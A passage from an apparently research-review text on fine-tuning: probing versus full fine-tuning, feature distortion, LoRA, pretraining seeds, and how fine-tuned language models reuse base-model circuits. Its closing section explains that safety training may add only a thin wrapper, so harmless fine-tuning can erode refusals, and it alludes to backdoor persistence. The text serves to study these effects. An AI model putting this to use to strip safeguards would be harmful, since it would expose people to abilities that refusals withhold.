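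The proof relies on the conserved quantity from the example. In directions absent from the training data, the student keeps the teacher's features, so it needs a nearly ideal head to do well there. But the head cannot become nearly ideal without the features also changing in the directions the training data cover, and a nearly ideal head is wrong for those changed features. The student therefore makes errors either on inputs in the directions the training data cover or on inputs in the directions they don't.

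Real networks are not linear, and the measured distortion was much milder than in the example. On a task with 17 kinds of animal, full fine-tuning moved the representations of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. Familiar images moved farther, as predicted, but only by about 13%, whereas the linear model leaves unfamiliar directions completely unchanged. Fine-tuning after a probe moved the representations of both kinds of image 17 to 19 times less. These results support the remedy more strongly than the explanation for the distortion.

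### Gains from probing first

The size of the benefit varied a great deal between collections, as these out-of-distribution accuracies show.

| Training images → test images | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches → photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10 → the same kinds of object from another collection, STL | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
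| Some varieties of 17 animals → other varieties | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Satellite images of North America → Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1, a close imitation of it | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

Most of the probe's average lead of 7 points over full fine-tuning comes from three of the ten collections: the sketch task and two ImageNet variants, one of artistic renditions and one of unusually hard photographs. On the other seven, the lead averages about 1 point. The sketch student also did worse than the probe on familiar sketches (84.5% against 89.4%), so part of its 24-point deficit may come from its small training set of about 20,000 images.

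The combined method beat full fine-tuning on all ten collections, by 9.6 points on average, and was 0.6 points better on familiar images. On every collection with figures for both, it beat the probe or came within a point of it. The combined method took no extra computation on ImageNet, because Kumar's team gave each of its two stages half the usual number of passes.

They also tried stopping full fine-tuning when it did best on the unfamiliar images, a point a developer could not normally know. Its average rose only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for a probe chosen the same way. This matches the example, where no stopping point was good.

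Full fine-tuning did better than the probe when the theory's conditions failed. The theory requires a good teacher and a substantial difference between training and test images. CIFAR-10.1 images barely differ from the training images. With a teacher whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse, full fine-tuning reached 71% on the unfamiliar animals, compared with 66% for the probe.

Training the head first also reduced the clustering among BERT's students, so a random head probably damages the copied features in the first steps of fine-tuning, while its weights are still far from useful values.

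### When the teacher lacks a feature

Kumar's proof for the combined method assumes that the teacher has every feature the student needs. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a student that has to learn one more. In their setting, the correct answer is a sum of *m* + 1 terms,

y = Σ max(0, w_i · x)

each of which depends on one direction w_i in the input. The copied network already has *m* of these directions exactly right. It also has one spare hidden unit, with very small weights pointing in a random direction, which must learn the last one.

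A probe cannot solve this task. With one term missing, the best head it can find compensates by giving the other *m* units weights different from their correct value of 1. Once full fine-tuning begins and the spare unit starts to learn, those weights have to change back, and the copied features change along with them, as in the worked example. Boursier and Flammarion conclude that probing first only delays distortion here.

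An alternative is to train the head much faster than the layer below it. In the limit, the head is always the best possible one for the current features, and only the hidden weights take time to learn. The spare unit then turns far faster than the others. Its weights are small, so a small change turns it, and the head compensates by giving it a large weight, which enlarges its gradient. Together, these effects make a unit's turning speed inversely proportional to the square of its length. A unit with a hundredth of the normal length turns 10,000 times as fast under the same pull, so it can reach the missing direction before the copied units have moved appreciably.

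They proved that this procedure recovers the missing feature from a number of examples proportional to *d*, the number of inputs, regardless of how many features the teacher already had. Learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of *m* × *d* examples. Starting from the teacher therefore reduces the data needed even for a feature the teacher lacks, because the student can use all its examples to learn that one feature.

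The proof needs strong assumptions. The inputs must be Gaussian, the answers must contain no noise, and the *m* + 1 directions must be perpendicular. It also assumes that the teacher's *m* features are perfect, that exactly one is missing, and that *d* is large compared with *m*². In lower dimensions, the spare unit may start in a direction from which training leads to a wrong solution.

Boursier and Flammarion also ran a simulation that dropped the perpendicular directions, with 20 copied features, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples. All methods except the probe fitted the training examples almost perfectly. On new examples, probing and then fine-tuning did well at first but ended with about as much distortion as ordinary full fine-tuning. Training the head quickly and the hidden layers slowly did much better, as did penalizing hidden weights for moving away from the teacher's, though both methods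 took many more passes over the data.

The gains measured on real images, where good teachers probably had most of the features their students needed, still stand. These findings suggest that a developer whose task requires new features should also use a lower learning rate for the copied layers. Too strong a penalty on movement can prevent small but necessary corrections to the copied features.

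### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA can still distort the copied features even though it leaves the teacher's weights frozen, because the low rank of its correction *BA* does not limit how large the change to a layer's output can be.

Unlike full fine-tuning, LoRA also changes a linear layer's features for an input *x* perpendicular to all the training inputs. Training changes the rows of *A* only along the training inputs, so A·x keeps its random initial value. *B* starts at zero but changes during training, so the correction BA·x is no longer zero, and its size depends partly on *A*'s random initial values.

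The two-input example shows the difference numerically. The teacher's b = (1, 1) stays frozen, and the student uses b + s·a. The number *s* corresponds to *B* and starts at zero, and the pair *a* corresponds to *A*. The head again starts at v = 0, and all the trainable numbers have the same learning rate.

| Method | Feature after training | Head | Prediction on (0, 1), where the truth is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
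| Full fine-tuning | (1.27, 1.00) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| LoRA, *a* starts at (0.5, 0.5) | (1.11, 1.10) | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| LoRA, *a* starts at (0.5, −0.5) | (1.11, 0.90) | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| LoRA, *a* starts at (0.5, −1) | (1.11, 0.80) | 0.90 | 0.72 |

LoRA changed the trained part of the feature less, because the correction started at zero and the head did more of the fitting. Whether LoRA did better or worse than full fine-tuning on the unseen input still depended on the random start. Training the head first would remove the error for LoRA too, since the loss would already be zero.

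This calculation doesn't give typical distances in a large network, which depend on the rank, the learning rate and the length of training. Kumar's team cited several earlier studies in which updating only a small part of a model helped on out-of-distribution inputs, which gives some reason to expect LoRA to preserve more. However, when they measured movement themselves, they compared full fine-tuning with and without a probe. Boursier and Flammarion treat LoRA as a separate class of methods. They note that freezing the *m* copied units and their head weights and training only the spare unit would be closer to LoRA, and would reduce their problem to learning a single unit.

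### Overlap between the teacher's features and the new task

Even a perfectly preserved feature is useful only if the student's task depends on it. In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025) worked out how much the teacher's and student's tasks must overlap for the features to be useful in deep linear networks, which have many layers but no step that replaces negative numbers with zero. For an input x, the teacher's correct answer is β_s · x and the student's is β_t · x, where the weight vectors β_s and β_t have length 1 and are separated by an angle θ. The overlap, cos θ, is 1 for identical tasks and 0 for unrelated ones.

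After the teacher trains from very small initial weights on unlimited data, its representation retains only one direction, β_s. A linear probe can rescale that direction but not rotate it, so the probe's error cannot fall below sin² θ, however many examples the student has.

Full fine-tuning can turn it. Let γ be the number of training examples divided by the number of inputs. Compared with training from scratch, full fine-tuning lowers the expected error by

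(1 − γ)(2 cos θ − 1) when γ is below 1, and by nothing when γ is above 1

The formula is the error of a network trained from scratch minus the error of a student that starts from the teacher's weights. With fewer examples than inputs, the data leave a share 1 − γ of the problem undetermined. The network trained from scratch has zero weights in that share, so its error is 1 − γ. The student keeps the teacher's weights there, so its error is (1 − γ)(2 − 2 cos θ), where 2 − 2 cos θ is the squared distance between β_s and β_t.

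Copying therefore helps when the angle θ is less than 60 degrees (cos θ above one half) and hurts when it is larger. These are the expected errors with half as many examples as inputs and no noise in the answers. A network that always output zero would have an expected error of 1.

| Overlap cos θ | Trained from scratch | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
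| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

When there are more training examples than network inputs, the data fully determine the solution, so the fine-tuned student ends with the same error as a network trained from scratch. Fine-tuned object detectors showed a similar result in 2018.

The analysis assumes that inputs for both tasks come from the same Gaussian distribution, so it concerns accuracy on familiar inputs and not the shifts that Kumar's team studied. Tahir and colleagues tested part of it on nonlinear two-layer networks by removing some of the target's features from the teacher's task. Frozen features again helped when data were scarce and hurt when data were plentiful. They tested only the training of a new head, so the 60-degree rule for full fine-tuning remains a result about linear networks.

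They also proved that common measures of the distance between two datasets need not predict whether copying helps. Two datasets can have similar statistics even when the teacher's features suit only one of them. A developer would learn more by fitting a quick probe to the teacher than by comparing images.

The best size for a representation also depends on the amount of data. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, analysed a teacher that finds the main directions of variation in unlabelled data and a student that fits a linear model on those directions. With abundant pretraining data and few labelled examples, keeping very few directions gave the lowest error. With little pretraining data, keeping more directions worked better because the teacher's estimate of the main directions was unreliable. The exact results assume Gaussian data with one dominant direction.

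### Inherited features that the task does not need

These models describe overlap with a single angle, which doesn't capture that a teacher can be right about some inputs and wrong about others. In *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) studied a model that has a separate weight for each of its *d* inputs. Each weight is a product, β_i = u_i · v_i, and training adjusts both factors. Only *s* of the inputs matter to the new task, and the teacher's nonzero weights indicate which inputs mattered to the earlier one.

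Fine-tuning from such weights acts like adding a penalty to the loss. For an input the teacher did not use, the penalty is |β_i|, the size of the student's weight. For an input the teacher did use, the penalty is zero if the student's weight keeps the teacher's sign and 2|β_i| if the sign flips. The student therefore inherits the teacher's choice of inputs and the signs of their weights, but the sizes of the teacher's weights hardly matter.

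If the answers contain no noise, the number of examples needed to find the correct weights is at most proportional to

s + f + m log d

where *f* counts inputs that the teacher used but the task does not need, and *m* counts needed inputs that the teacher missed or gave the wrong sign. Only those *m* inputs have to be picked out from all *d* candidates, which is the expensive part. For a task with a million inputs, of which 100 matter, a teacher that missed five and made no other mistakes brings the expression down from about 1,480 to about 170. Both numbers carry the same unknown constant, so only their ratio is informative.

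The useless inputs are harder to remove. Training doesn't penalize keeping one with its old sign, so it has no built-in tendency to drop it. Declèves' team proved that, with noisy answers and a suitable stopping point, the student finds every needed input and adds no new useless ones, but it may retain those it inherited, and more data does not in general remove them. An explicit penalty on all weights, weaker for the teacher's inputs, would remove them.

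A bias can also survive fine-tuning in this way. The irrelevant input can keep its weight even though it varies freely in the student's data, unlike a yellow square that never appears in the student's images. The proofs assume independent Gaussian inputs and nearly equal factors u_i and v_i, and the results for noisy answers also require fairly low noise. How often a bias survives this way in deep networks is unknown.

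### Teachers that differ only in their random seed

All these theories take the teacher's features as given. In practice, the features also depend on the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Yang and Park (2026) measured how much the seed matters in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* by training 278 small transformers that differed only in their seeds.

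The training texts described an artificial world based on 5,175 cities. They identified each city only by a number, in statements such as the distance between two cities. No text gave a city's location, so a network had to learn a map from seven kinds of geometric statement. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network on an eighth task, calculating the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities.

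During fine-tuning, the four cities in a question were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The out-of-distribution test mixed cities from both groups. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees, which happens by chance 6% of the time.

The 278 networks finished pretraining with losses within 5% of each other, but after fine-tuning, their out-of-distribution accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Of these, 216 scored no more than 0.205, which Yang and Park don't count as real success, and only 15 reached 0.30. The wide range therefore comes from a few unusually good teachers.

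The usual ways of choosing a teacher would have missed most of the top 15 teachers. The 27 networks with the lowest pretraining loss included two of them, about as many as a random choice would give. Accuracy on familiar questions was little better as a guide, because the median was 0.89 both for networks that could handle mixed questions and for those that could not. Fitting a linear probe for the new task before any fine-tuning worked better, but the 27 networks with the best probe scores still included only seven of the top 15.

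The fine-tuning seed affected accuracy less than the pretraining seed, which accounted for about 74% of the variation in a random sample of 43 networks, each fine-tuned ten times. Starting weights and data order both contributed. When Yang and Park recombined them across ten seeds, keeping only a good network's starting weights or only its data order did not reliably produce another good network.

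### Supplying and transferring a representation

These differences might have come from something other than the map, so Yang and Park intervened on the map directly. In one experiment, they added each city's true coordinates to the network's internal representation during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, accuracy stayed at 0.17, so the gain came from correct geometry and not merely from a distinct marker for each city.

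This experiment used a separate version of the setup, so its figures can be compared only with one another. Removing the supplied coordinates at test time reduced accuracy to chance or below, so the network depended on them. The 0.90 therefore shows what a network can do when given a correct map, not what better pretraining would achieve.

In a second experiment, Yang and Park transferred a learned representation from one of the three best networks, the donor, to a poor one. They trained the poor network on ordinary pretraining text, penalizing the squared distance between the two networks' representations at the fifth of their six layers, and kept this penalty during fine-tuning. For comparison, they used ordinary distillation on the same text, training the poor network to match the donor's predictions instead.

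The test was repeated on a network whose pretraining texts had never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. This network had formed two separate maps with no fixed position relative to each other. These are the out-of-distribution accuracies.

| Network receiving the distillation | Fine-tuning alone | Predictions distilled | Representation distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First poor network | 0.096 | 0.073 | 0.280 |
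| Second poor network | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.271 |
| Network with two separate maps | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.320 |

Distilling predictions raised how often the two poor networks' most likely next character matched the donor's, from 81% to between 83% and 84%. Two networks can therefore give nearly the same answers on the original tasks and still differ in what fine-tuning can turn them into. This result is consistent with work on subliminal learning, in which a teacher's outputs pass on its traits only to a student built on the same base model.

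Part of the gain came from keeping the donor's representation as a target throughout fine-tuning. When Yang and Park dropped the penalty after the first stage, one of the poor networks rose to 0.20 and then fell to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10. The transferred map evidently did not last through fine-tuning without the penalty.

Further training did not repair the networks with two maps either. After pretraining, Yang and Park gave these networks the missing statements about pairs of cities from both groups, but none of the 25 runs scored above 0.205.

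### Good teachers needed less change

Across the 278 networks, those whose weights changed least during full fine-tuning tended to do best on the mixed questions, with a correlation of −0.40. The difference was in the layers up to the fifth, where the best networks changed 5% to 15% less than typical ones. Networks with poor maps also learned the familiar questions, but apparently by reshaping their maps to fit those questions.

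Yang and Park tested this by penalising changes to each network's own fifth-layer representation during fine-tuning. Accuracy on familiar questions, which had been high for nearly every network, now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86 and better predicted accuracy on mixed questions. A developer could use the same penalty to check a teacher's features. If the student can no longer learn its task when its representation is kept nearly fixed, those features probably do not suit the task.

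This extends Kumar's account of distortion. In the worked example, the teacher's feature was perfect and full fine-tuning damaged it unnecessarily. Most of the 278 teachers had poor features for the new task, so preserving them would not have helped. When Yang and Park applied increasingly strong penalties on movement to four networks, two improved to between 0.30 and 0.40, while the other two, which had poor maps, stayed near chance.

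### The same test on two language models

Pythia is a family of open language models whose developers released ten versions of some sizes, each trained with a different seed. Yang and Park fine-tuned the versions with 160 million and 410 million weights on invented facts, such as which city a person lives in and which country the city is in. They then tested whether the models could name the country a person lives in when the training data had never included that question about that person.

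Full fine-tuning gave accuracies of 0.21 to 0.32 across the ten smaller models and 0.30 to 0.54 across the larger ones. For the weakest of the smaller models, distilling a stronger model's representation at layer 10 of 12 raised accuracy from 0.222 to 0.403. Keeping the model close to its own original representation raised accuracy to 0.256, so part of the gain from distillation would have come from any penalty on changing the representation. Distilling predictions gave about the same accuracy as plain fine-tuning.

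At layers 20 and 22 of the larger models' 24 layers, the transfer beat the same control in 22 of 24 combinations of donor, recipient, layer and penalty strength. It added little at layer 16. An earlier attempt at layers 8 and 12 with stronger penalties had failed, so the positive results come from settings the researchers found by searching. Every accuracy is the best a model reached during fine-tuning, so all of them are somewhat optimistic.

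Both Pythia models are tiny by 2026 standards, and the facts were artificial. No one knows whether seeds matter as much for a large commercial model, and few developers could afford to train one ten times to find out. Yang and Park also could not identify which property makes a representation good. Summary measures of the map's geometry barely correlated with the results, so a developer choosing between similar teachers still has to fine-tune each one, or at least fit a probe, and test it on the kind of unfamiliar input the student will receive.

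## What fine-tuning adds to a language model and what it reuses

A student language model usually keeps its teacher's final layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, because its answers are still text. The BERT students described earlier needed new heads because they had to choose among a few classes. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes how fine-tuning a student that writes text raises the probability of each token of the desired answer, given the question and the tokens before it.

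A language model usually goes through several rounds of training. It is first pretrained on a huge collection of text, then instruction-tuned on example requests and answers, and then trained by reinforcement learning from people's ratings, which also teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Another company may then fine-tune the released model for its own product. Each round starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so the student of one round is the teacher of the next.

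A student language model keeps its teacher's output layer, so it can still produce any text its teacher could, and an ability that is not needed for its new training data may remain usable. By contrast, a face recogniser with 65 outputs cannot name a traffic sign, whatever its copied layers still compute.

### A wrapper over an old ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning removes such abilities or only hides them. They say a model has a capability if a linear readout from one of its layers gives the right answer for every input in some range, even if the model doesn't output that answer.

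One study trained small transformers on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. One pretraining task was to count how often a given letter occurs. In one version, the letter to count was *a* in 99.9% of the counting examples and *b* in 0.1%. The study then fine-tuned the model to count only *b*, using strings in which *b* often occurred exactly once more than *a*. On those strings, the student could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

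Students that had seen little of *b* in pretraining took this shortcut and failed on strings where the pattern did not hold. When *b* had made up 30% of the pretraining examples, students learned to count it as long as some of the fine-tuning strings did not follow the pattern.

In the students that took the shortcut, fine-tuning had evidently added a small piece of computation, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper, on top of the old ability to count *a*. The students seemed to have lost this ability, but removing just 5 to 15 units restored it and made them worse at counting *b*. A linear probe could also still read the number of *a*s from the intermediate layers.

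When retrained to count *a*, students with the shortcut relearned it perfectly in about 3,000 steps, and students that had learned to count *b* properly did so in 100 to 1,000. A comparison model that had learned to count *b* in pretraining, but never *a*, needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

The pruning result held when the fine-tuning learning rate was a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At a tenth, the probe detected less of the old ability in the students that used the shortcut. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues used a tool that compiles a program into a transformer's weights, so they knew exactly how the model counted. Fine-tuning changed that computation only when the learning rate was higher and the data contained no shortcut. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate on a task for which the old ability is useful therefore probably just adds a wrapper, while a higher rate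 can change the old computation itself.

In a third set of experiments, Jain and colleagues used language models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models in three ways to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The figures are the share of stories with a twist, for models fine-tuned at the higher learning rate.

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
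|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and mix-and-match | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Two of the three methods had not suppressed twists very well to begin with. The fairest comparison is between the two models that started at 12%, and the one with earlier exposure to twists recovered faster. The samples seem to have been tiny, since all but one of these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth. The gap at 30 steps may therefore be nine stories against five. The training loss is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the comparison models never reached.

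### One circuit in four models

These models were small and their tasks were artificial. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for reuse in LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, and three of its students. Vicuna was trained on conversations with users. Goat and FLoat were trained on arithmetic, Goat with LoRA and FLoat with full fine-tuning.

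The task was to keep track of objects. The model read a text that placed seven objects in seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and had to complete "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. Training on arithmetic had raised accuracy from 66% to 82%, although that training involved no boxes.

Prakash and colleagues first worked out which attention heads LLaMA used. An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that carries information from one position in the text to another, and is unrelated to the output head. They ran the model on a text and on a scrambled version of it, then replaced the signal from one head to another in the original run with the corresponding signal from the scrambled run. If the probability of the right answer fell sharply, that connection mattered. They repeated this and discarded heads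 that added little, which left a circuit of 72 heads.

To test the circuit, they fixed every other attention head at its average output, which removes the head's contribution specific to a given text. The same 72 heads, chosen using LLaMA alone, gave these accuracies.

| Model | Full model | The 72 heads only | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% | 97% |
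| Goat | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored about zero. The old circuit therefore still accounts for most of the students' performance, and it works better in the arithmetic students than in LLaMA. That improvement explains less than half of their 16-point gain, however. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic students for circuits from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained nearly all of LLaMA's, so fine-tuning had recruited many more heads for the task.

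They next examined what information the heads pass on. Suppose one text puts a document, a pot and a cross in boxes X, Y and Z, and asks about box X. While the model reads this text, the researchers insert head outputs from a run on a second text, which asks about its third box. If the model now answers "cross", the third object in the first text, the inserted outputs must have carried a position. Heads in the middle of the circuit passed on positions in this way, and the last group used the position to retrieve the object. Each group had the same function in all four models.

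### Swapping activations between models

Two models with the same circuit could still encode information differently. Prakash and colleagues tested this by copying activations, the numbers a network computes for a given input, from the student into LLaMA. They ran both models on the same text, replaced the outputs of certain heads in LLaMA with those of the same heads in the student, and then ran the rest of LLaMA's computation.

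Copying only the heads that fetch the object into LLaMA raised its accuracy to the level of its students fine-tuned on arithmetic. Copying heads that pass on the position also improved accuracy substantially. If fine-tuning had changed how these heads encode information, LLaMA would have received numbers it could not use.

Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly improved how the circuit handles positions. The swap is strong evidence that the models still share a code, but weaker evidence about where the improvement arises. The heads that fetch the object come last, so their outputs already reflect every improvement earlier in the network. The study also covers only one task and one base model. Other base models may behave differently, since in Yang and Park's experiments even the pretraining seed affected what fine-tuning could achieve.

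### A direction that only the student acts on

Fine-tuning can also connect an old representation to a new behaviour. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and often backtrack partway, writing a word like "Wait" or "Hmm" and trying another approach. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies this backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. This student starts from the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and trains on text written by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, so it combines copied weights with distillation.

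Ward and colleagues collected 300 of the student's chains of working and had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked. They then ran the same texts through the base model and computed

v = average activation shortly before backtracking − average activation overall

at layer 10. The best results came from tokens 8 to 13 places before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. They computed a second vector in the same way from the student's own activations. The cosine similarity between the two was about 0.74.

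Adding either the base model's vector or the student's own to the student's activations during generation made the student backtrack more, and the two vectors worked about equally well. Adding either vector to the base model's activations did not make it backtrack more. Passing the vector directly through the output layer shows that it does not simply raise the probability of "wait".

The base model already represented something that comes before backtracking, perhaps doubt about the current line of working, but this did not lead it to backtrack. Ward and colleagues describe the change as repurposing. Their result is also evidence that fine-tuning added something, because the link from the representation to the behaviour exists only in the student. The direction is only part of the mechanism, since the student sometimes backtracked without it and often did not backtrack when it was present.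 Random noise also produced some extra "Wait"s. Ward and colleagues studied only one pair of models.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, measured how much of a reasoning model's gain its base model could supply. They compared nine pairs of base and reasoning models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Four of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning, four on text generated by R1, and one, QwQ-32B, on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning.

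For each pair they built a hybrid that works token by token:

1. Both models read the problem and the answer so far. If they agree on the next token, the hybrid outputs it.
2. If they disagree, a classifier reads the reasoning model's activations and picks one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
3. The hybrid adds a vector for that kind of step to the base model's activations, about 37% of the way through its layers.
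4. The base model then chooses the token.

The reasoning model controls when each kind of step happens, and the base model carries it out. If this hybrid does well, the base model probably already had the necessary abilities.

The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for the models trained on R1's text, but its results match that figure only if QwQ is included. The four distilled models alone average about 8%. Three of the nine pairs share the base model Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them the fairest comparison. These are their accuracies on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

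| Fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| Training on R1's text | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning (QwQ) | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation gives it new ones. Learning from its own attempts can only reinforce what a model sometimes does already, but the R1 text used for distillation may contain kinds of reasoning step that the base model lacks. Controls on two of the models trained by reinforcement learning support the method: choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to 20–28%, and using vectors in random directions made the hybrid perform worse than the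 base model.

Small models and easy problems raise the 76% average considerably. For the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, with 7 and 32 billion weights, the hybrids recovered 88% and 94% of the gain on school arithmetic but only 49% to 60% on the two sets of harder problems. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the scores for distilled models may be low either because the students learned new kinds of step or because the method failed to find vectors that produce those steps in the base model.

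For the distilled pair that Ward's team studied, the hybrid recovered almost none of the gain, between −5.5% and 1.2% depending on the test. This agrees with Ward's finding that no vector made the base model backtrack. A base model can thus contain a representation without producing the behaviour when steered along it.

### Whether reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities

Other work suggests that reinforcement learning needs to change very little in a model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) replaced most of the training with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a layer's activations for every input. At many layers, a single trained vector recovered a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning. Vectors trained in one model often kept some of their effect in a closely related one. Venhoff and colleagues cite a similar result for LoRA, where rank-1 corrections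 recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance.

A small change to the weights can still make a large difference to what a model can do. Training may make an existing ability reliable, so that a student always solves a problem its base model solves once in a hundred attempts, or it may add the ability to solve problems the base model would fail in any number of attempts. The accuracies above don't separate these cases because they come from one answer per problem for the base model and the hybrid, but they show that a base model with good guidance can solve many problems it gets wrong alone. The 14-point gap on MATH500 between the hybrid and the 32-billion-parameter reinforcement-learning model could come from new abilities or from guidance that 5 to 15 vectors are too few to express.

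*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) argues that fine-tuning makes a broader change. It treats a chain of reasoning as a path through the model's activations that switches between a few hidden states, each with its own rule for how the activations change. In models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, reasoning models had more distinct switching patterns than their base models. This fits the view that fine-tuning reorganises the whole computation, though a model that used its old abilities in a better order would also switch differently. Transplanting the reasoning model's dynamics into base models improved their performance on hard problems, so the base models could evidently use them.

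### Comparing two models feature by feature

The experiments so far each looked for a particular mechanism. A broader method, the crosscoder, learns a single dictionary of features for a base model and its student. For an input *x*, it approximates the activations of both models at the same layer as

h_base(x) ≈ Σ f_j(x) · d_j,base + b_base

h_student(x) ≈ Σ f_j(x) · d_j,student + b_student

The strength f_j(x) of feature *j* is the same in both lines, but each model has its own direction *d* for it. If d_j,base has length zero, the feature appears to exist only in the student.

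Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that features that seem unique to a fine-tuned model often are not. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights. An ordinary crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Most were artefacts of the crosscoder's training, which penalises the length of every direction. This penalty can shrink a feature's direction in the base model to zero when that model uses the feature only weakly. The crosscoder may also represent the same information in the base model through a combination of other features.

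To detect this, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of each supposedly new direction best fitted each model's activations. The ratio of the two amounts is near zero for a feature specific to the chat model and near one for a feature equally present in both. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features, instead of penalising length, largely avoided the problem.

Many of the features that passed this test were easy to interpret. Some responded to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own feelings, and several responded to different kinds of requests that the chat model refuses. They also affected the output. Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activations and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. For the first nine tokens they measured, adding the more chat-specific half of 3,176 features closed 50% of the gap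 between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own, while adding the other half closed 6%.

Chat training did more than rearrange the features the models share. But a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs, and this study covered only one layer of each model.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, modelled the change in computation instead. Between its attention heads, a transformer has feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. For every block, they trained a small extra network *T* so that

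block_base(x) + T(x) ≈ block_student(x)

with very few units of *T* active at once. Each unit then stands for something that fine-tuning changed. The base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the student had trained on R1's text. With the base model's blocks plus *T*, and the rest of the student unchanged, the combined model typically recovered 50% to 90% of the student's gain in accuracy. Without *T*, it showed little sign of reasoning.

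A language model then sorted 7,000 of these units by the texts that activated them. About 48% responded to ordinary language, 37% to technical content in mathematics, science and code, and 8.6% to anything typical of reasoning models. Hu and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of reasoning training may come from better subject knowledge. That is plausible, but the count gives a rare unit with a large effect the same weight as one with little effect. The texts were also worked solutions to reasoning problems, which may have inflated the share of technical units.

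Hu's team also traced words of hesitation such as "wait" to about 5,600 units, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these units cut answer length by more than half without lowering accuracy on three of four tests. Ward's team had measured backtracking by counting the same kind of word, and cited evidence that backtracking explains much of the gain from reasoning training. Hu's result suggests that many of these hesitations contribute little to the answer, so the behaviour easiest to trace to the base model may not be what improves the student.

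### Why refusals are easier to lose than abilities

Developers rely on fine-tuning to stop a model from using abilities that could do harm. If this training adds only a wrapper, the abilities remain, and later training can accidentally damage the wrapper. Jain and colleagues drew this conclusion about safety training, although their experiments were on counting and plot twists. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken chat models' refusals.

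The earlier calculation for backdoors helps to explain the asymmetry. Training protects a behaviour if the gradient for the new data also supports it. Harmless fine-tuning data constantly use the model's general knowledge of language, so they tend to maintain it. They contain few or no requests that the model should refuse, so little or nothing in them corrects a change that weakens refusals. A model that loses a refusal can also immediately give the answer it would have withheld, whereas it would have to relearn a lost ability.

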